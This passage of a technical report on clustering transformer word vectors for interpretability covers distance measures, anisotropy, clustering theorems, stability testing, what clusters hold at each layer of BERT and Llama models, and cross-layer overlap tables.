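Here $E$ is the number of pairs that two random partitions with the same cluster sizes would both put together on average.

For the six points, the single-linkage partition has clusters of five and one, so it puts 10 pairs together. Ward's partition has clusters of four and two, which makes 6 + 1 = 7 pairs. Both partitions put together the six pairs among 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.3. There are 15 pairs in all, so $E = 10 \times 7 / 15 = 4.67$ and

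$$\text{ARI} = \frac{6 - 4.67}{8.5 - 4.67} \approx 0.35$$

Moving one point to the other cluster lowers the chance-corrected agreement to about a third of the way from chance to a perfect match. Without the correction, the agreement would be 67%, because the partitions treat 10 of the 15 pairs alike. The correction is essential when K is large. With 1,000 clusters of equal size, almost every pair of tokens lies in different clusters, so two random partitions would agree on about 99.8% of pairs.

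### Cosine and Euclidean distance

Researchers usually compare word vectors by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two vectors. Cosine similarity depends only on their directions, and is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The two measures can give very different results when all the vectors share a large component, which shifts them all away from zero.

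The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999, so they look nearly identical. Without the shared 100, they become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0. Their Euclidean distance is 1.41 in both cases, because the 100 cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other. With a third vector, the offset can also change which neighbour is nearest by cosine.

| Pair (without the offset) | Cosine without offset | Cosine with offset of 100 | Euclidean distance, either way |
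|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 0) | 1 | 0.9998 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.9999 | 1.41 |

Without the offset, (0, 3, 0) is the closest match for (0, 1, 0) by cosine, since the two vectors differ only in length. With the offset, the other vector is the closest match.

Ward clustering and ordinary k-means use Euclidean distance, so subtracting the shared offset from every vector doesn't change the clusters they return. A large offset therefore cannot explain anything about the BERT clusters of Dalvi and colleagues. The offset does matter for methods that compare directions, such as spherical k-means, which Garg and colleagues offer as an alternative way to choose the starting prototypes for their codebook. It scales every vector to length 1, clusters by cosine, and then multiplies each centroid by the average length of its members. Once training starts, their method assigns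 vectors to prototypes by Euclidean distance, so the cosine affects only the starting point.

The usual measure of such an offset is the average cosine between randomly chosen pairs of vectors (*Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, 2025). If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be about 0. An uneven spread is called anisotropy, and the classic evidence for it in contextual vectors is Ethayarajh's 2019 study. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that the vectors of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 occupied a narrow cone, with average cosines approaching 1 in the upper layers. That summary probably obscures a difference between the models, because *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that Ethayarajh found less anisotropy in models that read in both directions, such as BERT, than in models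 that read only from left to right.

Newer measurements still find the effect, but its size varies greatly. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* found that neither BERT nor Llama spreads its vectors evenly, and that the cosines in all the Llama models it tested jump at the second layer and then fall. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 for the raw internal states of Mamba-130M, a small model with a different architecture, against about 0.99 in earlier work on BERT vectors averaged over a whole text. The angles between vectors are about ten times smaller at 0.9999 than at 0.99. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the embeddings of six modern models and found about 60 times more anisotropy in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B than in the next most anisotropic one. Embeddings are the vectors that enter the first layer, so this result may not carry over to the contextual vectors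 higher up. Anyone who clusters by cosine therefore has to measure the offset in the particular model and layer they use.

### Coordinates that drown out the rest

Euclidean distance shares a weakness with cosine. If one coordinate varies far more than the others, it determines nearly every comparison. Suppose an invented vector has three coordinates. The first is 50 when the word opens a sentence and −50 otherwise, and the other two separate the verb "trump" from the name.

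| Occurrence | Raw vector | Standardised vector |
|---|---|---|
| Verb, opens sentence | (50, 1, 0) | (1, 1, −1) |
| Verb, elsewhere | (−50, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Name, opens sentence | (50, 0, 1) | (1, −1, 1) |
| Name, elsewhere | (−50, 0, 1) | (−1, −1, 1) |

In the raw vectors, the two verbs are 100 apart, while the verb and the name that open sentences are only 1.41 apart. The cosine similarities of these pairs are −0.9992 and 0.9996, so with K = 2, clustering by either distance or cosine similarity groups the words by position. Standardising subtracts each coordinate's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that every coordinate varies equally. The two verbs are then 2 apart and the two sentence openers 2.83 apart, so the clusters become verbs and names.

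Transformers do have coordinates like this, which Timkey and van Schijndel named "rogue dimensions" in 2021. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) recounts how they showed that a few such coordinates dominate cosine similarity and hide the quality of the rest of the vector, and how they corrected the cosines by standardising. The same paper cites work from 2024 that found single coordinates with values in the thousands in large language models and called them "massive activations". It also cites a 2001 argument that a few large coordinates can dominate Euclidean distance in high dimensions.

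Under Euclidean distance, a large coordinate affects a clustering only if its value varies between vectors. A coordinate that equals 3,000 in every vector cancels out of all the distances. If it equals 3,000 in one of every fifty tokens and is near zero in the rest, those tokens will end up in clusters of their own, whatever the words mean. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by computing the spread of each coordinate, which takes seconds.

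Several corrections exist, and they change different things.

| Correction | What it does | Effect on Euclidean clusters | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | subtracts the average vector | none | none for Euclidean distance; changes the neighbours under cosine |
| Standardising | also gives every coordinate the same spread | can be large | magnifies coordinates that hold only noise |
| Removing top components | centres, then deletes the few directions along which the vectors vary most | can be large | deletes whatever information lay there |
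| Whitening | gives every direction the same spread and removes correlations | can be large | magnifies noise in all the weak directions |

*Kronecker Embeddings* traces the third option to Mu and Viswanath, who observed in 2018 that fixed word vectors share an average direction and a few top components that mostly reflect word frequency. Deleting these improved results on tasks that used the vectors. *Compression Hacking* (2025) describes such corrections as a way to remove non-semantic information that word vectors share. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* whitens word vectors before testing them for social bias.

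Researchers designed these corrections to make similarity scores match human judgements of meaning, not to explain models. Clusters based on meaning are easier to interpret than clusters based on frequency or sentence position, so a correction can make an explanation more plausible. But a model may well use frequency or position when it predicts, and clusters can't reveal that information once a correction has removed it. Uncorrected distances can also mislead, because the next layer multiplies each vector by learned weights, which can amplify a coordinate that hardly varies and suppress one that varies a lot. So neither raw nor standardised distances measure how much the difference between two vectors affects the rest of the network. It is sensible to cluster both raw and standardised vectors and see which groups appear in both.

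### What two theorems say about the choice of method

Mathematics does not single out one clustering method as correct. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method can satisfy three modest requirements at once. Scale invariance requires the partition to stay the same when all distances are multiplied by the same number. Richness requires that every possible partition of the items be the output for some set of distances. Consistency requires the partition to stay the same when items in the same cluster move closer together and items in different clusters move farther apart.

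The proof uses two partitions, one nested in the other. Suppose a method can return both the coarse partition {people}, {towns} and the finer {politicians}, {athletes}, {towns}. By consistency, the method must return a given partition whenever the distances within its clusters are small enough and the distances between them are large enough. One can construct data in which the politicians are extremely close together, as are the athletes, and the two groups are a moderate distance apart. At one scale, these data meet the condition for the coarse partition. If every distance is multiplied by a large enough number, they meet the condition for the finer one, because politicians and athletes are now far apart while the members of each group are still close together. Under scale invariance, the result cannot change, so no consistent, scale-invariant method can return both partitions, although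 richness requires that it can.

Clustering methods used in practice give up one of the requirements. Kleinberg shows that single linkage stopped at K clusters keeps scale invariance and consistency but loses richness, because it can only return partitions with K clusters. If it stops at a fixed distance instead, it gains richness but loses scale invariance. The leaders algorithm also depends on a fixed distance, which would mean something different in every layer. Hawasly and colleagues avoid this problem by searching for the distance that reduces the data to a chosen size.

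K-means fails consistency. In an invented case with K = 2, 100 names (first names and surnames) are all at a distance of 1 from each other, and two towns almost coincide, each 1.1 from every name. The total spread is smallest with the names in one cluster and the towns in the other. If the distance between any two first names then shrinks to 0.1, as does the distance between any two surnames, and all other distances stay the same, consistency requires the clusters to stay the same too, because only distances within a cluster have shrunk. But keeping those clusters would leave a spread of about 25, while k-means can reduce it to about 3 by giving the first names their own cluster and putting the surnames with the towns.

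For word vectors, giving up richness means that the analyst has to choose the number of clusters. With k-means, a word can end up grouped with different words because vectors elsewhere in the space moved, even though those movements made the old clusters tighter. The theorem concerns how a method behaves across all possible sets of distances, so it does not show that the vectors of a particular layer lack clear groups. Where groups lie far apart, most methods will find the same ones.

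Carlsson and Mémoli studied how much the tree of merges changes when the distances change slightly. They describe a tree by its heights, where the height for two items is the linkage value at which they first share a cluster. For single linkage, they prove that if no distance changes by more than ε, no height changes by more than ε. Complete and average linkage have no such guarantee. Their counterexample for complete linkage has three points, at 0, 1 and 2. The two neighbouring pairs are tied, and their version of the algorithm merges tied clusters at the same time, so all three points join at height 1. If the last point moves outward even slightly, it joins only at a height above 2.

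Exact ties are rare among vectors with several hundred decimal components, but near-ties cause the same jump, for example when the third point moves from 2.01 to 1.99.

| Third point | First merge | Height at which 0 and 1 join: single | Complete | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 0 with 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.99 | 1 with 1.99 | 1 | 1.99 | 1.49 |

Moving the point by only 0.02 doubles the height at which 0 and 1 merge under complete linkage and triples it under Ward's rule. The theorem as stated does not cover Ward's rule, but this calculation shows that its merge heights can jump in the same way.

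The guarantee for single linkage is less useful than it sounds, for two reasons. First, it covers the tree but not the partition made by cutting the tree at a fixed K. In the table, single linkage with K = 2 also goes from {0, 1} and {2.01} to {0} and {1, 1.99}. Second, single linkage is prone to chaining. Carlsson and Mémoli prove that as the number of samples grows, the single-linkage tree converges to a description of the region they come from, regardless of how densely they fill each part. If word vectors form one continuous cloud with denser patches, as the failure of the elbow method suggests, single linkage would recover the cloud but not the patches. Carlsson and Mémoli conclude that a good method should take density into account. For word vectors, the guarantee is therefore a reason to check the results of Ward clustering, but hardly a reason to switch to single linkage.

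### Choosing the number of clusters

Dalvi and colleagues chose K = 1,000 by trial after the elbow and silhouette methods failed, and the later studies used 400 to 600. Hawasly and colleagues describe anything from 600 to 1,000 as a satisfactory balance. The original criterion for choosing K was a cluster size that suits a human reader, which is a matter of plausibility. Cluster size also depends on the amount of data. Hawasly and colleagues kept K at 600 when they went from 245,000 tokens to 906,000, so the average cluster grew from about 410 tokens to about 1,500. Dalvi and colleagues had concluded that K was too low when many clusters had more than 1,000 tokens.

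The harm from a poor choice of K depends on the algorithm. Under Ward's rule, partitions with different K come from the same tree, so every cluster at K = 600 is a union of clusters at K = 1,000. Going from 1,000 clusters to 600 takes 400 merges, which leave at least 200 of the original clusters unchanged. A smaller K can make the explanation of a word broader, from "politicians" to "names", but it never separates words that were in the same cluster at a larger K.

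K-means, by contrast, can put two points together at a larger K after separating them at a smaller one. For the six points, its best partition with K = 2 separates 2.1 from 3.3, but its best partition with K = 3 is {0, 1}, {2.1, 3.3} and {4.6, 6.1}, which puts them together. Changing K can therefore change the content of an explanation based on k-means, not just its level of detail.

Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, found that repeated k-means runs agreed less as the number of clusters, K, rose, though agreement stayed far above the chance value of 0. They wanted to know why the word probabilities of language models predict people's reading times better than probabilities based on human guesses at the next word. One hypothesis was that models distinguish between words of similar meaning, such as "couch" and "sofa". To remove that ability, they grouped GPT-2's vocabulary with k-means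 and replaced each word's probability with the total for its cluster. They used six values of K between 20 and 1,000, ran k-means five times for each, and computed the ARI for every pair of runs.

GPT-2's vocabulary vectors are static, with one vector per token regardless of context, so the result is only a guide to how contextual vectors would behave. Still, an unstable partition need not undermine every conclusion drawn from it. With 80 clusters, the fit to reading times hardly varied across the five runs. The value of K had more influence, as the pattern of statistically significant results was the same from K = 80 upwards but differed at 40 and 20. Nair and Oh were interested in a total over many words, whereas LACOAT shows the reader one cluster for one word, so any change in that cluster's membership changes the result.

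Stability can also be used to choose K. *Assessment of Stability in Partitional Clustering Using Resampling Techniques* links stability to the choice of K and studies k-means by drawing repeated samples from the data and looking at the distribution of the ARI. But if agreement generally falls as K rises, as Nair and Oh found, picking the most stable K will tend to favour a few very large clusters. It is fairer to compare the stability at each K with that of artificial data of the same size, made by shuffling each coordinate separately across the tokens. Shuffling keeps the spread of each coordinate but destroys the relations between coordinates. A value of K is then interesting if the real vectors give much more stable clusters than the shuffled ones.

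### Checking stability at one layer

The simplest check is to run the algorithm again with another seed. K-means needs this check because its result depends on the starting centroids. For the six points with K = 2, starting from 0 and 6.1 gives {0, 1, 2.1} and {3.3, 4.6, 6.1}. Starting from 4.6 and 6.1 gives {0, 1, 2.1, 3.3} and {4.6, 6.1}, where the algorithm stops because every point is closest to its own centroid. The ARI between the two results is 0.32. Hawasly and colleagues used ten starts, which makes the worse outcome less likely.

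Ward clustering uses no random seed, so repeating it on the same vectors in the same order always gives an ARI of 1 and doesn't test stability. The clusters can still be unstable, because a different sample of news sentences would have produced different vectors. If the point 0 is removed from the six, Ward's rule gives {1, 2.1} and {3.3, 4.6, 6.1}, so removing a point at the far end of the line moves 3.3 to the other cluster. On the five remaining points, the ARI between the old and new partitions is 0.17. Complete and average linkage change in the same way. Single linkage keeps its clusters when 0 is removed, but removing 3.3 breaks its chain and changes them.

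A proper test therefore repeats the clustering on altered data, and it needs a score for each cluster as well as for the whole partition. The ARI counts pairs, so large clusters dominate it: a cluster of 1,000 tokens contributes about 100 times as many pairs as a cluster of 100. Hennig addressed this in 2007 with a method that assesses each cluster separately, noting that very stable and extremely unstable clusters can occur in the same partition. His score is the Jaccard coefficient, the number of items that two clusters share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them:

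$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The procedure draws a new sample from the data, clusters it, and finds the new cluster with the highest Jaccard similarity to each original cluster, counting only the items in the sample. It repeats this many times and averages these highest values for each original cluster. In the example without 0, the first cluster is reduced to {1, 2.1, 3.3}. Its best match is {1, 2.1}, so its score for that run is 2/3, and the second cluster happens to get the same score.

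Hennig's own software page, R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, recommends 100 repetitions and gives a rough scale for the averages.

| Average Jaccard | Reading |
|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | highly stable |
| 0.75 or more | stable |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | there is some pattern, but its exact members are doubtful |
| below 0.6 | not to be trusted |

A cluster counts as dissolved in a single run if it scores 0.5 or less. The scale applies to the bootstrap, which draws as many items as the data contains, with replacement, so some items appear several times. Other options include drawing a random half of the items without replacement, or replacing 5% of all items with random noise.

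For contextual vectors, drawing half the data is probably the better choice because it avoids duplicates. Under Ward's rule, copies of the same vector merge without increasing the within-cluster sum of squares and then act as a heavier point, which distorts later merges. Each half should consist of whole sentences, because the vectors of words in one sentence influence each other through attention. Half the data also needs about a quarter of the memory and time. Hawasly and colleagues needed 13.8 processor hours for Ward clustering of 245,000 tokens, so one run on half of them should take about three and a half hours, and 100 runs about two weeks of processor time for a single layer. According to R Documentation, fewer runs can still be quite informative, and twenty would take about three days.

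The same scores can be used to compare settings, such as raw and standardised vectors, or Ward clustering and k-means. However, the Jaccard value can be misleading when comparing different values of K. If a cluster of 200 tokens splits into two clusters of 100, the Jaccard value is only 0.5, although the two partitions do not contradict each other. A better measure for this comparison is the share of each small cluster that lies inside a single large one, which is 100% in this example.

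An auditor who cares about one prediction can apply the check to one word. The words that share a cluster with "tedious" in nearly every repeated run are the dependable part of the explanation. A word that shares its cluster in a third of the runs should not be shown to the reader as a reason for the prediction.

Clusters can also score high on stability without being valid. R Documentation warns that a very inflexible method can produce such clusters. For example, K-means with K = 2 will split a long, evenly filled cloud of vectors across the middle in every sample, even though there is no gap there. A dominant coordinate also makes clusters stable, because it dominates every sample equally. The clusters of sentence openers in the "trump" example would therefore pass Hennig's test easily. Repeated occurrences of one word may also stay together because their vectors are similar. To check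 whether a cluster reliably groups different words, a researcher can leave out pairs of the same word when computing the agreement between runs.

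## What the clusters contain at different layers

Each layer has its own partition, so even a cluster that passes every stability test is only one of several possible explanations of a word. Yu and colleagues give an example from a RoBERTa model they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For one negative sentence, they looked up the cluster of the most important token at each of three layers. In the starting vectors (layer 0), the cluster held comparative and superlative adjectives, both favourable and unfavourable. In layer 6, it held unfavourable adjectives and adverbs. In layer 12, the most important token was [CLS], so the cluster consisted of other sentences from the training data. An auditor would therefore explain the same prediction by grammatical form, negative words or similar reviews, depending on which of these layers they picked.

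### From spelling to grammar

The human annotators saw only clusters from BERT's last layer, so Dalvi and colleagues used the automatic labels to compare layers. They counted how many clusters in each layer matched each set of categories.

| Categories | Example | Where BERT's clusters match them best |
|---|---|---|
| Shared letter sequences | words containing "ace" | starting vectors, then a steady fall |
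| Suffixes | words ending in "-est" | lower-middle layers |
| Word lists based on meaning | family relations, directions in space | starting vectors and lower layers |
| Parts of speech and other grammatical tags | past-tense verbs | middle and upper layers |
| Capital letters | names | rising towards the upper layers |
| Position in the sentence | first words | last layers only |

The letter sequences come from the tokeniser's word pieces. If two words each have two pieces and share one, half of each averaged starting vector comes from the shared piece, so the words lie close together whatever they mean. By layer 12, only 2% of the clusters matched a letter sequence. Clusters based on suffixes persist into later layers, probably because suffixes carry grammatical information. For example, "-ful" turns a noun into an adjective, while a sequence such as "ome" has no grammatical function.

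The declining match with the meaning-based lists does not necessarily mean that the clusters capture less meaning. The lists come from WordNet, a dictionary database, and LIWC, a psychological word list, which both classify words regardless of the sentence they appear in. A layer that separates the verb "trump" from the name Trump will match such a list less well, even though it distinguishes the meanings better. Annotators also gave semantic labels to most of the last-layer clusters they saw.

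Dalvi and colleagues scaled each published curve so that its highest point equals 1. The curves therefore show in which layer a category peaks, but not which category is most common in a layer. In layer 12, for example, only five clusters matched a suffix, far fewer than matched a part of speech.

Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the analysis on seven models with 12 layers each. This time they chose about 25,000 more frequent words, with ten occurrences each. The pattern mostly held, with letter sequences, suffixes and meaning-based lists matching best in the early layers and grammatical categories in layers 8 to 10. It also held with 600 clusters instead of 1,000, and with a second sample of rarer words.

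The models differed more in their last layers. BERT kept many of its grammatical clusters to the end, while XLNet and multilingual BERT lost a large share of theirs. ALBERT changed less from layer to layer than the others, which fits its use of the same parameters in every layer. Sajjad and colleagues also found that more than 98% of the clusters matching a pattern of capital letters consisted of named entities, so the increase in such clusters in deeper layers is largely an increase in clusters of names.

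Averaged over all layers, the share of clusters that matched any category ranged from 43.6% in XLNet to 72.4% in XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that training on many languages makes a model learn more linguistic properties. Parts of speech matched 38.9% of the clusters in multilingual BERT's best layer, 18 points more than in the uncased English version, which gives this idea some support. But multilingual tokenisers also cut words into smaller pieces, and letter sequences alone matched up to 48% of the clusters, so a high total can reflect spelling as much as grammar.

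Cluster size is another possible source of error. Sajjad and colleagues point out that a cluster containing only "good" and "great" counts as a perfect match for adjectives. If one layer has more tiny clusters than another, it will score higher even if its vectors are no better organised. None of the curves includes a score for random groups of the same sizes, which would show how much of the rise and fall is due to small clusters.

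### How fine-tuning changes the upper layers

The results so far describe models trained only on general text. Fine-tuning, which produced the film-review classifier, changes what the upper layers contain. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) clustered word vectors from the original and fine-tuned versions of BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT, using the same texts for both. They used 600 clusters, required a 95% match and ignored clusters with five or fewer different words, so their percentages can't be compared with the earlier ones.

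Training BERT on film-review sentiment reduced the share of its clusters that matched a part of speech from 17.6% to 11.2%, averaged over all layers. The drop was much larger in the top layers, where the share fell below 5%. When BERT was trained on part-of-speech tagging instead, about 84% of the clusters in its last layers matched a tag, compared with at most 23% in any layer of the original model. The upper layers evidently reorganise to suit the new task.

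Fine-tuning for sentiment reorganises the clusters around the sentence's sentiment label. Durrani and colleagues called a cluster positive or negative if at least 95% of its tokens came from sentences with that label. The original models had no such clusters in any layer. After fine-tuning, they appeared in the final layers of BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, and from layer 3 onwards in ALBERT. Models trained to detect hate speech developed similar clusters, but models trained on MNLI, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, did not. Single words rarely determine the answer in MNLI, so clusters of words may be the wrong unit for explaining such a model.

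Durrani and colleagues also compared the clusters of the two versions. Even in the starting vectors, only 52% of BERT's clusters had a counterpart after fine-tuning on sentiment, and the overlap disappeared towards the top layers. They conclude that all layers change substantially. That may be too strong for the lowest layers, because Ward clustering can give different clusters when the vectors move only slightly. A fair comparison would first cluster two slightly altered copies of the original vectors and count the clusters they share.

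The same team tested whether putting a word from a polarised cluster in front of a sentence changed the classifier's label. Words from toxic clusters made ALBERT label harmless sentences toxic in up to 91.5% of cases, but words from non-toxic clusters never produced the opposite change. In BERT's sentiment model, the rate was 41% to 45% in both directions. This is good evidence that the classifiers react to individual words, but weaker evidence about the clusters, because the added word gets a new vector in its new sentence, which may belong to a different cluster.

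The switch from general to task-specific clusters can be abrupt. Yu and colleagues measured how often the most important token in a sentence belonged to a cluster dominated by the predicted label. In BERT's sentiment model, this happened for 31.9% of sentences in layer 9 and 99.6% in layer 10. In RoBERTa, the figure was already 99.6% in layer 9.

If nearly all members of a last-layer cluster come from negative reviews, the cluster mostly repeats the model's prediction without showing which features of the text led to it. Yu and colleagues consider the last layer's clusters the most informative explanations because they agree best with the prediction. A cluster from below the switch agrees less well but may reveal more about the reasons for the prediction, provided that the model uses it.

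### Larger models and examples in the prompt

Large language models can learn a task through further training or from a few solved examples in the prompt, which is known as few-shot prompting. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 school and university subjects. The study used the vector of the prompt's last token at each layer to represent each question, so the clusters are groups of questions rather than words.

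The clustering method looks for regions where the vectors lie close together. It estimates the density around vector $i$ as

$$\rho_i = \frac{k}{N V_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of vectors and $V_i$ the volume of a ball that reaches to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k = 16$. Each peak in density starts a cluster, and the surrounding vectors join it. If the density between two peaks is not significantly lower than at the peaks themselves, the method merges them. The researcher sets a significance level but no number of clusters, so the number can vary by layer. In Llama 3 8B with few-shot prompts, there were 60 to 70 clusters in most of the first half of the network and 10 to 20 in the second.

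Doimo and colleagues then used the adjusted Rand index to compare the clusters with the subjects of the questions and with the answers, which are always A, B, C or D.

| Model | Subjects, early layers, five examples | Answers, late layers, five examples | Answers, late layers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.40 | about 0.45 |
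| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | below 0.05 | about 0.20 |

Without examples in the prompt, the agreement with subjects stayed below 0.27 in all three models. The examples seem to help the early layers sort questions by subject, but repeated text could explain part of the effect. The examples come from a set with only five questions per subject. If each prompt draws on its own subject, as is usual for MMLU, all five-example prompts on chemistry contain the same five chemistry questions. They would resemble one another even in a model that detected only repeated text.

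In the late layers, fine-tuning again produced clusters that follow the label, as it did in BERT. But the smaller models show that a model can perform well without such clusters. Doimo and colleagues fine-tuned each model until it was about as accurate as it was with five examples in its prompt, yet the few-shot versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral had almost no answer clusters. In the last layers of Llama 3 8B, a single cluster held 70% of the questions. An auditor who looked only at the clusters would conclude that the few-shot model had not yet determined its answers, even though these layers come just before the output.

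The effect of fine-tuning also appears in larger models, but these results cannot establish whether Llama's word clusters also shift from spelling to grammar across layers. The study predates the leading models of 2025 and 2026.

### Assigning a new word becomes less reliable

LACOAT's classifier assigns new words to clusters more accurately at some layers than at others. Yu and colleagues trained the classifier on 90% of the clustered vectors and tested it on the rest, counting an assignment as correct if it matched the cluster in which Ward's rule had placed the vector.

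| Model and task | Layer | Correct cluster ranked first | Among the first two | Among the first five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, parts of speech | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 | 92.7% | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| | 12 | 84.2% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| BERT, sentiment | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 10 | 83.1% | 92.7% | 97.8% |
| | 12 | 68.2% | 83.2% | 94.2% |
| Llama 2, sentiment | 8 | 49.5% | 68.1% | 86.4% |
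| | 16 | 61.9% | 81.0% | 95.0% |
| | 32 | 66.5% | 82.8% | 94.9% |

With 400 clusters for sentiment, random assignment would be right 0.25% of the time, so even the lowest figure reflects real structure. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline in BERT to clusters lying closer together in the upper layers, which makes the classifier confuse neighbours. The classifier's high top-five accuracy supports this explanation. It fits Llama 2 less well, because that model's accuracy is lowest in layer 8 and then recovers.

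The perfect scores in BERT's lower layers come from an easy test. The data contain up to 20 occurrences of each word, and these have very similar vectors in the lower layers. When a random tenth of the vectors is held out for testing, nearly all of them belong to words that also appear in the training data, so the classifier only has to recognise the word. This is harder in the upper layers, where context has moved the vectors for each word further apart. Holding out whole words would be a harder test and would better show how the method handles new vocabulary.

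An explanation that names a single cluster doesn't show this uncertainty. In the last layer of BERT's sentiment model, nearly one word in three goes to a different cluster from the one Ward's rule chose. If an explanation relies on three words and the errors are independent, all three assignments will be correct only about 31% of the time (0.68³). Not every error matters, since the wrong cluster may be another group of unfavourable adjectives. Researchers can use the merge tree to judge how different the two most likely clusters are. If the clusters are siblings, the explanation can show their union, which is broader but more dependable, and if they are far apart in the tree, it should show both.

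### Why clusters can miss what a layer holds

BERT's starting vectors include each word's position in the sentence, but this information did not shape the clusters at that stage. Dalvi and colleagues found clusters of words that begin a sentence only in the last layers.

Clustering can miss a distinction that is present in the vectors if other differences are larger, and under Ward's rule the advantage of the larger differences grows with the square of the distance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sport words and finance words are 10 apart in one direction, while singular and plural words are 1 apart in another. Separating the topics then reduces the spread 100 times as much as separating singular from plural, so with two clusters the algorithm will split the words by topic. The next layer may still respond more to the smaller difference. If it multiplies the first direction by 1 and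 the second by 20, a change of topic alters the result by 10, while a change from singular to plural, which the clusters miss, alters it by 20.

Adding clusters increases the number of properties a partition can separate, but only slowly. Making every cluster uniform in $m$ independent yes-or-no properties takes at least $2^m$ clusters, one for each combination. A partition into 1,000 clusters can therefore cover nine such properties (512 combinations) but not ten (1,024). A vector of 768 numbers can represent far more, each in its own direction. Properties of real words are often correlated, which reduces the number of clusters needed, but gradual properties increase it, because Ward's rule may cut a long continuous range into many slices.

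A linear probe doesn't have this problem, because it learns which direction separates the categories, however small the differences between them are. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, compared the two approaches in image models. They trained networks on broad classes, each made up of several narrower classes, without showing the networks the narrower labels. They then tested how well clustering and linear probes recovered the narrower classes at each layer. In the image network ResNet-50, probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth. Clustering scores also rose overall, but they clearly fluctuated between neighbouring layers, so a dip in the clustering score is poor evidence that a layer has lost information.

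The few-shot results for Llama 3 8B fit this account. Doimo and colleagues note that a flat boundary can separate the answers perfectly even when the vectors form no density peaks, because many vectors may lie close to the boundary on the correct side. The same reasoning may apply to grammar in fine-tuned BERT. Two 2020 studies, one by Merchant and colleagues and one by Mosbach and colleagues, found that fine-tuning changes the upper layers without erasing the model's linguistic knowledge. Durrani and colleagues found that part-of-speech clusters nearly vanish from those layers. These findings can both be right if fine-tuning adds large sentiment differences and the grammatical differences remain but no longer determine the clusters.

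Clustering and probing agree fairly well on which layers of the original BERT are best for syntax. Sajjad and colleagues note that earlier probes for grammatical phrases did best in layers 7 and 8, close to where the matching clusters are most common. So a cluster in a layer is useful evidence that the layer separates those words, but a missing cluster is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

Nguyen and Kornblith trained the same image network three times from different random starts. The layer-by-layer curves were almost identical, but the clusters agreed poorly across runs in most layers. The BERT curves of Sajjad and colleagues also stayed similar when the data and K changed, but that doesn't guarantee that any particular cluster would persist.

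### Choosing and reporting layers

Some rules follow for anyone who uses clusters as explanations:

- Choose the layer before looking at any explanations, and give the reason. A person who browses all 13 partitions will probably find at least one sensible-looking cluster for almost any word.
- For a fine-tuned classifier, plot the share of clusters dominated by one label in each layer. To study what led to a verdict, start below the point where this share jumps. In the BERT sentiment model, that means layer 9 or lower.
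- Cluster the starting vectors as a baseline. If "tedious" and "dull" already share a cluster there, attention to the rest of the sentence did not bring them together.
- Report the actual number of matching clusters and how many different words they contain. Add the score for random groups of the same sizes.
- State the accuracy of cluster assignment for the chosen layer, preferably on words that the classifier has not met. A figure from layer 2 is no guide to layer 12.
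- Train a linear probe before claiming that a layer lacks some property.
- Don't transfer a layer number from one model to another. Nguyen and Kornblith found that adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, moved the best layer of an image model to an earlier position without improving its best score.
- Say whether the vectors come from before or after normalisation. Doimo and colleagues took theirs after the normalisation step at the start of each layer, so their distances are not those of the raw residual stream.

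## Following clusters from one layer to the next

Clustering each layer separately doesn't show which clusters in one layer correspond to those in the next. Comparing their word lists isn't enough, because two clusters of card terms may contain different occurrences of the same words. To find out which clusters carry over, a researcher has to track which cluster each occurrence belongs to in each layer.

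### The overlap table

The researcher first clusters the same tokens in both layers, using the same algorithm and settings, and then counts how many tokens each lower-layer cluster shares with each upper-layer cluster. The counting takes a single pass through the data, even with 1,000 clusters per layer. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 tokens, where rows are clusters in layer 8 and columns are clusters in layer 9.

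| | Card terms | Names | Percentages | Money | Sentence openers | Other clusters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card terms | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 40 |
| Surnames | 5 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 45 |
| First names | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 40 |
| Numbers | 0 | 0 | 38 | 36 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| Words in "-ing" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| Other clusters | 13 | 15 | 2 | 4 | 22 | 719 | 775 |
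| Total | 50 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 750 | 1,000 |

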